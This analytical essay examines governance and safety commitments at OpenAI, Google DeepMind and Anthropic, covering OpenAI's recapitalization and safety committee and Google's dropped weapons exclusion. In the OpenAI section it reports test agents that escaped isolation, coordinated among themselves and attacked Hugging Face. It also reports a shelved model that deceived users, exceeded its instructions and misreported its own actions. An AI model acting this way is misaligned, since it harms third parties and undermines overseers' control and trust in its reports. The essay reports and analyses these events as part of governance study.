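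A more immediate weakness is that the two boards have nearly the same members. When the recapitalization closed, the nonprofit had eight directors, including Altman, and seven of them also sat on the company's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives "to avoid fragmented governance" as one reason for the overlap. But the nonprofit's power over the company depends on its directors being willing to overrule the company's board, and these seven would be overruling themselves. They have a duty to pursue the nonprofit's mission, but on the company's board they must also weigh shareholders' interests, except on safety matters. The attorneys general responded with annual training for directors on the two sets of duties and a requirement that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board.

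The power to appoint directors also has a commercial use. Not For Private Gain cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover by Musk. If most of the nonprofit's directors are loyal mainly to the company, the appointment power will protect them from large shareholders but do little for the public.

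### When safety comes first

On most questions, directors of OpenAI Group must balance shareholders' financial interests with the public benefit and the interests of others the company affects, as directors of any public benefit corporation must. On "safety and security issues", they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI had to write this rule into the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, and the company cannot change the article that states its mission without the nonprofit's written approval.

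OpenAI's new structure gives its mission less priority than the old one did. Until October 2025 the mission came first in every decision, including whom to accept money from and which products to build. It now comes first in only one class of decision, and OpenAI has not published how it interprets the limits of that class. A decision to release a model that might help someone attack computer networks clearly falls within it. Lobbying against a safety law probably doesn't, and the critics regret that the rule does not explicitly cover it. Harder cases include how much computing power to give safety research and how soon to promise a product to a large customer.

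The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over releases. OpenAI formed it in 2024 with Altman as a member, and that September made it an independent oversight committee without him. OpenAI said the committee would have authority, "along with the full board", to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. After that change, the members were Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist, who chairs it; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

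Under the California memorandum, the committee remains part of the nonprofit and can require changes to the company's safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models". It can do this even if a model falls below the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own policies. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. Kolter cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

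OpenAI thus kept the committee's authority and gave it a stronger legal basis. Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). The exact scope of those powers depends on a resolution of the nonprofit's board dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

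California can take OpenAI to the San Francisco Superior Court if it breaches the memorandum, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. Members of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. The company must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission, which Delaware law alone would not require.

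The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to:

- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the company's mission;
- a loss of the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors, or another material cut in its Class N rights;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The notice gives officials time to go to court, but the memorandum does not give them a veto or set fines. The nonprofit must give advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority, with no minimum period.

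Officials can also act under their general authority over charities. If the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, they could argue that its members had breached their duty to the nonprofit's mission. But they would need to know about the decision, and the committee's proceedings are confidential. Jennings told the *Financial Times* that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". The attorneys general negotiated in detail here, which counts against the view that they rarely use their power over charities. However, negotiating one large transaction is easier than supervising a company's safety decisions every month.

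### The nonprofit's share of very large profits

All shareholders now hold the same type of stock, whose value rises with the company's. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* put Microsoft's stake at $135 billion. Microsoft extended its access to OpenAI's models to 2032, including any that count as AGI. Under the previous deal, it would have lost that access if OpenAI had declared that it had built AGI. Not For Private Gain also dates the end of this AGI exclusion to the restructuring. The exclusion was based on a commitment that the nonprofit would govern AGI. OpenAI dropped that commitment, which the critics suspected would have been hard to reconcile with a stock market listing.

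The end of the profit cap changed what the nonprofit would receive if AGI were enormously profitable. Suppose OpenAI eventually distributes $1 trillion in profits. Under the 2023 terms, as Schizer described them at the Musk trial, the first $275 billion would have paid everyone's capped returns, including about $6 billion for the nonprofit. The nonprofit would also have received the remaining $725 billion, for a total of about $731 billion. If four annual increases of 20% had raised the $275 billion threshold to $570 billion, the nonprofit would still have received about $436 billion. With 26% of ordinary shares, it would receive $260 billion.

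If profits are smaller, the nonprofit does better under the new terms. On total profits of $200 billion, it would have received at most $6 billion under the old terms and would receive $52 billion under the new ones. The old and new terms give it the same amount when total profits are about $363 billion, using the lower threshold, or about $762 billion, using the higher one. These figures are approximate because investors who joined after 2023 would have raised the threshold further, OpenAI has not published its final caps, and future share sales will dilute the 26%. Even so, the nonprofit gave up a claim on most of the profits from extreme success, the outcome for which OpenAI had created the cap, in exchange for a larger share of the profits from ordinary success.

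The warrant restores part of that claim. It entitles the nonprofit to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. If the number of shares stays the same, the price target corresponds to a company worth roughly $5 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant would bring. The critics also worry that the warrant gives the nonprofit a financial reason to prefer speed, when its committee is supposed to slow unsafe releases.

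Opinions differ on whether the nonprofit received a fair price. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI writer cited by Transformer, argued that a sale at market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, and California agreed not to object provided the terms were fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) stressed that the nonprofit would have large resources before AGI arrives as well as after. He announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for work on disease and on making society more resilient to AI. By September 2026 the nonprofit's stake was worth almost $200 billion.

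### Does the benefit-corporation form protect the right thing?

Legislators designed the public benefit corporation for ordinary companies, whose directors may fear that shareholders will sue them for sacrificing profit. The benefit-corporation statute eases that fear by allowing directors to weigh a public purpose alongside profit. A company that starts out with a duty to its shareholders can therefore use the form to protect its mission from them.

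Unlike the directors of an ordinary company, OpenAI's directors already had to put the mission first, so an instruction to "balance" it against shareholders' interests gave those interests a weight they had not had before. The enforcement rules also favour shareholders, since large shareholders can sue over the balancing duty and the people the charity is supposed to benefit cannot. When a charity controls the business, the public benefit form therefore protects directors from a shareholder threat they did not face, while giving the public little protection against the directors' decisions.

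This objection applied fully to the December 2024 plan, which would have made the nonprofit an ordinary shareholder. It applies less to the final version, because the attorneys general removed safety and security from the balancing test and left the power to appoint directors with a charity they supervise. But these protections are conditions of OpenAI's restructuring, so another charity that adopted the same corporate form would not automatically receive them.

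Not For Private Gain's organisers still thought the restructuring went against OpenAI's charitable purpose, but they made a substantial case for the concessions. They considered the safety-only duty the most important. They expected the attorneys general to be more active than before, even though the nonprofit now controlled less of the business. Officials can check specific promises more easily than a general duty to humanity, and OpenAI must keep giving them information at the regular meetings.

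The critics' third argument was that OpenAI had recommitted itself to a clause in its Charter when it promised to use the Charter's principles in pursuing its mission. Under that clause, OpenAI would stop competing with a rival close to AGI and assist it instead. A Delaware official called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But OpenAI did not put the Charter in the company's certificate of incorporation, which would have made it legally binding. Six months later OpenAI issued the new principles, which according to Euronews no longer included the clause. In September 2026 the critics were asking OpenAI whether it still stood by the clause.

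The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen took a harder line. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged them to reject the deal, arguing that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then reinstated him. Public Citizen and Not For Private Gain disagree about how much formal control is worth once staff and investors have shown that they can defeat it. If Public Citizen is right, the attorneys general preserved a power that the nonprofit could no longer use. Not For Private Gain's view is more plausible for decisions about individual models, because a committee that delays one release asks much less of employees and investors than a board that dismisses the chief executive, and is less likely to provoke a revolt.

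### The word "safely"

US charities describe their mission in public annual tax filings, and Fortune (2026) reviewed all of OpenAI's. The filings for 2016 and 2017 gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity. Later filings described AI that "safely" benefits humanity. Willison's comparison showed that the filing for 2024 gave the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and did not mention safety.

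Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who studies organisational accountability, told Fortune that neither the nonprofit nor the company now has a mission that explicitly refers to safety, so "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it".

OpenAI regards the change as one of wording. It says it rephrased its mission in 2019 without changing the goal, which it planned to pursue mainly by building "safe AGI". On this account, the 2024 filing brought the tax form into line with language OpenAI had used for years. OpenAI still includes safety when it discusses the mission on its website. Delaware's officials have also described the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of the technology.

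The tax wording is weak evidence of a change in behaviour, and the new duties on directors have more legal force. But those duties make Ebrahim's concern more serious, because directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions, and the mission does not specify how much risk is acceptable. A director could sincerely conclude that releasing a powerful medical model quickly would do humanity more good than another month of testing. The Charter's section on long-term safety favours caution, but it does not legally bind the company.

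### What the Musk verdict decided

The jury in Musk's lawsuit found against him in May 2026 because he had sued too late. A court can dismiss a late claim without deciding whether the defendant did anything wrong.

The verdict was a victory for OpenAI, but the jury did not find that its leaders had honoured their charitable obligations, or decide whether investors had made OpenAI abandon its mission. The verdict also left the conditions of the recapitalization unchanged, because the California memorandum does not affect either side's rights in other litigation. The trial contributed to the study of OpenAI's safety commitments mainly through its evidence, which included the first account under oath of how the safety committee had used its powers.

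### Whether the committee has blocked a release

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality. At the trial, however, he testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain (2026). It had also caused delays by asking for more data before its final review, and he said that OpenAI had not resisted.

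The committee has delayed releases twice but is not known to have blocked one permanently. The public does not know which models it delayed, for how long, or whether it did so before or after the recapitalization. The delays are still better evidence of OpenAI's commitment to the committee than the committee's formal power alone. They tested that commitment in a limited sense, because a delay makes a company lose time.

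The largest known failure of OpenAI's safety procedures since the restructuring happened during internal testing, before any release. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the models being tested had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of them joined the attack, stealing internal credentials and copying private code.

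OpenAI had received warnings. Staff noticed agents communicating in May but did not understand the significance. On 27 June the people responding to suspicious activity linked it to one of OpenAI's evaluations and advised that stopping it "was not required". The company resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July after agents had crashed an internal server. It did not realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack, which Hugging Face had already made public.

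OpenAI assigned the safety committee to oversee its investigation, but has not said whether the committee knew of the earlier warnings. Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee could have supervised testing at that level of detail. The committee's members work part-time, and the critics found no public sign that the nonprofit had hired staff to support them, although it had hired some to give away money. No evidence has emerged that investors asked OpenAI to keep the tests running. The decisions look more like misjudgements by people who did not understand what the models were doing, though better staffing for the committee would have cost OpenAI very little.

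The critics also objected to the Frontier Governance Framework, a policy OpenAI published in May to comply with California's SB 53 and a European code of practice. The new policy is weaker in several respects than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which remained in force. It largely covers models released to outside users, while the older one also applies to models that staff use internally. OpenAI works with outside testers under the older framework, but only "may" ask for outside input under the new one. California can penalise OpenAI for breaching the new policy, so the older framework's stricter promises have less legal force. Any company, however it is funded, would have a reason to promise less in a document that exposes it to penalties, so the weaker policy is poor evidence of pressure from investors.

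### Delayed and abandoned models

OpenAI became more cautious that summer. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped training new models for two weeks while it improved the isolation of its test environments and increased its monitoring of agents (Fortune, 2026). On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, its next model, so it expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days later it paused more work on its models. Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

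These steps took time while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had intended to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached a critical level of capability, so that staff would know which safeguards to apply. It had not done so when Astra approached that level, so it was working out the safeguards as it went. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

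OpenAI went further on 28 September, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version of the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. It showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. It also did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it accurately reported its own actions (Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

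OpenAI had expected the model to power ChatGPT and its coding product, so holding it back is the clearest case since the recapitalization in which the company gave up something valuable because of a safety test. Commercial motives may have contributed, since customers do not want software that exceeds its instructions and hides what it has done, and a serious incident could have damaged the planned listing. The public explanation came from an executive rather than the safety committee. The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's managers will hold back a model, but not that the nonprofit could force them to.

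### Staff, directors and the planned listing

On 9 September the alignment researcher Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. His appointment gave the committee a member who knows the technical problem well and has publicly expressed concern about it. It may also satisfy the requirement for a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, since he described joining that board and mentioned no seat at the company.

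The other recent appointments are less reassuring to the critics. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards, and each runs a company that OpenAI's website features as a customer. The board of OpenAI's public benefit corporation decides for itself whether such a relationship compromises a director's independence.

OpenAI also lost several people who had worked on safety. Digital Market Reports wrote in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) that David Robinson, who had led the writing of the company's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. The company also dismissed three safety researchers that autumn. They appealed to the safety committee and two other oversight bodies in an open letter. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and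 Balesni denied leaking information to the press and said their dealings with outside organisations were within the limits of their jobs. They feared that the dismissals would discourage colleagues from raising concerns or working closely with outside auditors.

Their letter gives only one side of a personnel dispute, and neither they nor Robinson is known to have blamed investors. But if they are right about the effect on their colleagues, the committee would be the first to suffer, because part-time directors learn about problems largely from employees and outside testers. Its power to halt releases is of little use if it hears about a danger too late. OpenAI's board had already learned in 2023 how much its authority depended on what the company's leaders told it.

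The next change of funding will probably be a stock market listing. On the day of the recapitalization, Altman said OpenAI would likely need one to raise enough money for more powerful models. On 8 June 2026 the company announced that it had filed preliminary paperwork with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026)). The filing was confidential, which lets the regulator review a draft before investors see it, and OpenAI stressed that it had not decided when to list (Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026)). By September OpenAI was reportedly planning to list in 2027 or sooner.

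The nonprofit would keep control after a listing for as long as it holds its Class N shares, and only its own board can decide to give them up. Most of that board's directors also sit on the board of the company that wants to raise money through the listing. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the listing will preserve the nonprofit's control rights and the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right.

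## DeepMind's sale to Google and Google's pledge on weapons

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, five years before OpenAI was founded with the same goal of building AGI. It relied on venture capital at first. *Google buys artificial intelligence startup DeepMind for $500 million*, a report from the time of the sale, put DeepMind's funding at more than $50 million and its staff at about 50. DeepMind's backers included Musk and Thiel, who later donated to OpenAI.

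Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. It confirmed the purchase but not the price, which press reports put at between $400 million and $650 million. Facebook had been in advanced talks with DeepMind until late 2013, so the founders had some bargaining power. They reportedly used it to get Google to commit to an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology.

### The two conditions of the sale

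Neither company has published the sale agreement, so the evidence for both conditions comes from journalists and from what Hassabis said later.

Several outlets reported on the ethics board at the time. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* described it as a condition of the deal and said it had "no idea" what that meant in practice. Three years later, the Guardian had repeatedly asked both companies who sat on the board and whether it had met, but had received only one answer on the record. The answer came in January 2016, when Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened the board, that it was "progressing very well", and that its discussions were confidential because it was an internal body.

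According to a 2024 TIME investigation of DeepMind's military ties, the board met only once, and Google soon replaced it with a company-wide ethics policy. The policy was a poor substitute because it left no board members to question managers or refuse them permission, and so removed the independent judgement the board was meant to provide.

The evidence for the military ban is indirect but fairly strong. TIME reported that DeepMind's leaders had secured a promise that Google would never use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. In a later interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) said to Hassabis that DeepMind's sale had involved him signing a contract that ruled out military use. Hassabis did not dispute this and defended the change of policy. The ban's exact scope is uncertain because some accounts mention surveillance and others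 mention only military uses or weapons.

Google never announced that the ban had ended. DeepMind worked fairly independently for years, but in 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. The combined unit built the Gemini models, which Google sold through its cloud business to customers that included governments and armed forces. By then it was hard to say which technology was DeepMind's and therefore covered by the ban. One employee told TIME that military work "isn't really our decision any more".

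The promise was also difficult to enforce from the start. Google had made it to a company it then owned, so DeepMind could hardly sue its parent. The founders may have kept personal rights under the contract, but no one has reported that they tried to use them.

### The health review panel

DeepMind set up more open oversight of its work in health care. Its app Streams gave doctors and nurses at several hospitals in Britain's National Health Service real-time information about patients. In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of unpaid outside reviewers, who could examine the health unit's work and publish what they found.

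In July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator found that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken the law in handling patients' data for Streams. A year later the panel urged DeepMind to be clearer about its business model and its ties to Alphabet, Google's parent company.

In November 2018 DeepMind announced that Google would take over Streams. DeepMind had repeatedly promised never to share patient data with its parent company, and MIT Technology Review's *Google’s decision to absorb DeepMind’s health division has sparked privacy fears* described the move as weakening that promise. DeepMind replied that the hospitals would still control their data. It also said that a panel designed for a British unit was unlikely to suit a global business, and the panel ended.

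The panel ended because Google owned the health unit and merged it into its own operations. Google could have appointed a new panel with a wider remit. The old panel's published criticism shows that it had been doing its job, but its existence depended on the company it was reviewing.

### The attempt to win independence

DeepMind's founders spent years trying to recover some of the control they had sold. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the founders had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use. They reasoned that no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over, and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

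Google had strong financial reasons to refuse DeepMind a nonprofit-style structure. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google covered such losses because it hoped to use the research in its products. Under that structure, Google would have been paying for work it no longer controlled.

DeepMind was in a much weaker position than OpenAI because it sold control first and then asked for part of it back, while relying on its new owner for each year's budget. OpenAI's nonprofit held control before the investors arrived, so the investors had to negotiate for every right they gained. Weiss's point about staged financing applies especially to a subsidiary, which cannot go to another investor if its parent refuses to fund it.

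### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

Google's own pledge on weapons came from a dispute with its staff. In 2017 the company joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees objected when they learned of the work, and some resigned. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) describes months of internal debate before the company responded.

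Google first said that it would not renew the contract. On 7 June 2018, only days later, it published its AI Principles (CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*). Google called them "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions. Along with seven general objectives, it listed four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
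- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The pledge was narrower than the promise DeepMind had reportedly obtained four years earlier. Google said in the same document that it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care and search and rescue, and would look for more such work. The weapons exclusion also depended on a technology's "principal purpose". It would arguably have allowed a general cloud service that an army used to choose targets, because the principal purpose of such a service is to store and process data.

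Still, the pledge led Google to give up a chance at revenue. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Google might have lost anyway, because it lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, but the withdrawal still means that its commitment to exclude weapons work has been tested.

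These decisions had a lasting effect on Google's reputation. The *New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on the company in 2026 because it had dropped Maven.

In 2018, DeepMind and its founders signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, also signed. The pledge went further than Google's principles on these weapons because it covered support as well as direct development.

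### Protests over cloud contracts

The next disputes were about general-purpose services, which the principles hardly covered. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract, Google and Amazon supplied cloud computing to the Israeli government. In April 2024 TIME revealed that Google had a direct agreement with Israel's defence ministry.

On 16 May nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking their leaders to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, end military users' access to DeepMind technology, and set up a new governance body to keep such users out in future. Three months later Google had done none of these things, according to four people who spoke to TIME.

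Google replied that Nimbus was not aimed at highly sensitive or classified work, or at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence, and that customers had to accept its terms of use. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told staff in June that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. This promise, made ten years after the sale, was much weaker than a commitment to keep DeepMind's technology away from the military altogether, because it covered only what DeepMind itself did.

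Google's acceptable use policy prohibited violence, but several employees told TIME that privacy protections left the company with little insight into how governments used its infrastructure. If they were right, Google could not reliably tell whether a customer was breaking the rule.

### The removal of the weapons exclusion

On 4 February 2025 Google rewrote its AI Principles and removed the list of excluded applications. The table compares the original with the later version, *Our AI Principles*.

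| Subject | 2018 principles | Principles after February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No technology whose main purpose is to injure people | No specific rule |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | No specific rule |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them | Appropriate human oversight to align with them |
| Overall harm | Proceed only if benefits substantially outweigh risks | Develop and deploy where likely benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |

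Google gave its reasons in *Responsible AI*, a post that Hassabis co-wrote. It argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that governments and international bodies had since published standards of their own. It also said that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

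When Perrigo asked whether he had compromised to get the chance to build AGI, Hassabis added that the world had become more dangerous and that democratic values might not prevail. He also argued that capable open models, whose weights anyone can download, were already available for any purpose, so Google should concentrate its custom work on areas such as cyber defence and biosecurity. He maintained that "nothing's changed about our principles", because they had always required benefits to substantially outweigh harms.

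He was right that the balancing test dated from 2018, but the weapons and surveillance exclusions were separate from it and applied even if Google thought a particular weapon would do more good than harm. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026), a research scientist who resigned over military work, argued that a principle is valuable because nobody can reason their way out of it later. A company can reasonably change its mind about military work, but Google dropped the exclusions when it did so, and its managers now make each decision under the remaining test.

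The argument from open models is somewhat persuasive for ordinary software, since a customer Google refused could use a free alternative. It is weaker for the most capable systems, and Hassabis conceded that open models were not quite as good as the best private ones.

Turner also pointed out that Google cannot weigh the benefits and harms of a military customer's work, as the balancing test requires, if it does not know what the customer is doing. The problem became more serious in April 2026, when Google accepted a Pentagon agreement covering "any lawful government purpose". Two years earlier, TIME's sources had described the same lack of information about cloud customers.

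Google took no new investment before the change, so money could have influenced it only through the prospect of sales. Hassabis partly supported this explanation when he said that work with governments also helps Google enter other regulated industries, such as banking and health care. No public evidence shows that a customer asked for the change. OpenAI and Meta had relaxed their own limits on military use in 2024, and a new US administration had taken office two weeks before Google's announcement. Commercial interest, competition and politics all favoured the change, and the available evidence is not enough to separate their effects.

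### Why later protests achieved less

Staff continued to object, but achieved less than in 2018. In February 2026 Turner organised a petition asking Dean to stop any military deal that allowed autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and about 250 employees signed it. He also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Turner says those staff never gave him an assessment. More than 600 employees later asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work, shortly before news of the Pentagon agreement broke. British DeepMind staff then began campaigning for a union, which would be the first at a leading AI developer (Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

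Turner is an interested witness, and outsiders cannot check his descriptions of private conversations. But the outcomes clearly differed, probably in part because Google had more to lose by 2026. Maven was a small contract for a company of Google's size. By 2026, refusing the Pentagon could have put other government business at risk, and Turner believed that the US government's monopoly cases against Google gave it another reason to comply.

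In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its proposal was among the successful ones. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an ethics review. Google's internal review could evidently still stop a project with an obvious connection to weapons, even without a written exclusion. A general agreement to supply AI is harder for reviewers to judge because it does not name such a project.

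### What DeepMind publishes

DeepMind continued to publish openly after its sale to Google, and for most of its time under Google it was one of the most open large AI laboratories, at least in science. It published a description in a scientific journal of AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. In 2021 it released the code for AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, along with a free database of predictions. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared a Nobel prize for this work in 2024.

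DeepMind's practice of sharing its research began to change as the research became more commercially valuable. DeepMind published a paper on AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 but withheld the code for six months, while Isomorphic Labs, its sister company, was using the model to look for drugs. After scientists complained, DeepMind released the code with limits on commercial use.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers. DeepMind could delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Some researchers said it had become harder to publish work that might help a competitor or reflect badly on Gemini. DeepMind said it still published hundreds of papers a year.

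A six-month delay is a much smaller restriction than OpenAI's decision to withhold the basic details of GPT-4. But if the researchers were right about work that reflected badly on Gemini, the review also affected safety, because unfavourable results are the ones outsiders most need. The timing suggests that competition mattered more than the sale itself, since DeepMind had already belonged to Google for over a decade. Ownership still mattered indirectly, because Google had more to lose from publishing DeepMind's research once it became the basis of Google's products than when it was remote from the main business.

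In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish safety information with each significant new model. It weakened that commitment in 2025, when it published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. An AI governance expert told Fortune that the report was "meager".

Google did better with Gemini 3 later that year. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a published account of how staff tested the model against the company's danger thresholds and why they thought it safe to release. Google also publishes model cards, which summarise how it built a model, what the model does and what it is for. It gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments from independent testers, including Apollo Research.

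### Safety practices that grew under Google

When Google bought DeepMind, no developer had written a safety framework for advanced models. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and was the third of the leading developers to adopt such a policy. The framework centres on critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. Staff test models against these levels and prepare protections in advance against misuse of the models and theft of their weights.

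Google DeepMind has since expanded the policy. Version 2.0 appeared on the same day as the revised AI Principles and included recommendations on security and a section on deceptive alignment, the danger that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. In September 2025, version 3.0 added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Google thus made its rules on dangerous capabilities more detailed while loosening its rules on military customers. The policy covers what a model might do on its own or enable criminals or hostile states to do, but not which governments may buy it.

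Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. It added tracked capability levels (lower thresholds that let staff monitor a model before it becomes critically dangerous) and a stronger security standard called level 2+. According to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026), the new standard covers three types of dangerous capability. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judged the update an improvement overall but found that its new governance section was thin and that Google still relied mainly on its own judgement.

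The other oversight bodies are internal too. Google DeepMind's launch review forum approves the release of models, and an AGI Futures Council advises on long-term risks. The council's members come from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board of directors, so it does not provide the outside scrutiny that an independent ethics board might have.

Google's ownership is hard to credit for all these gains, because Anthropic and OpenAI adopted frameworks first under quite different funding. Google's wealth did help pay for testing on a scale few independent companies could match. In 2025, one of its internal teams ran more than 350 exercises in which staff tried to make its AI systems behave harmfully.

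Authority moved further from DeepMind's founders in August 2026, when Hassabis gave up daily management to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Pichai (Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026)). Kavukcuoglu said that the mission of building AI responsibly would not change. Dean left at the same time to start a public benefit corporation, in which Google will invest. He said that outside a listed company he could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests.

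The second change affected the people who assess Gemini's risks. About 90 of them, including specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear threats, were to move in September from DeepMind to the Google unit that handles public policy and government relations, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, on the Russian technology site iXBT. The move could make the assessors more independent of the researchers whose models they test, but it could also bring them closer to colleagues who defend Google's interests before regulators.

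Soon afterwards Google showed that it would accept a commercial cost for safety. On 30 September it limited access to Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, to a restricted group for the time being (Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). Two weeks later, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the company's approach to the model's safety and security. Google was then struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and an earlier Gemini model had been months late, so it had good commercial reasons to release Argon widely at once. Its decision to wait is stronger evidence of commitment than the framework's growing length, though Google's own managers made that decision and could reverse it.

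## Anthropic from early backers to the stock market

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. They included Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president. They feared that companies were not developing AI for the good of humanity, and set Anthropic up as a public benefit corporation. No charity controlled it, so it could sell ordinary shares without the kind of conversion OpenAI later went through.

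### From sympathetic backers to Gulf funds

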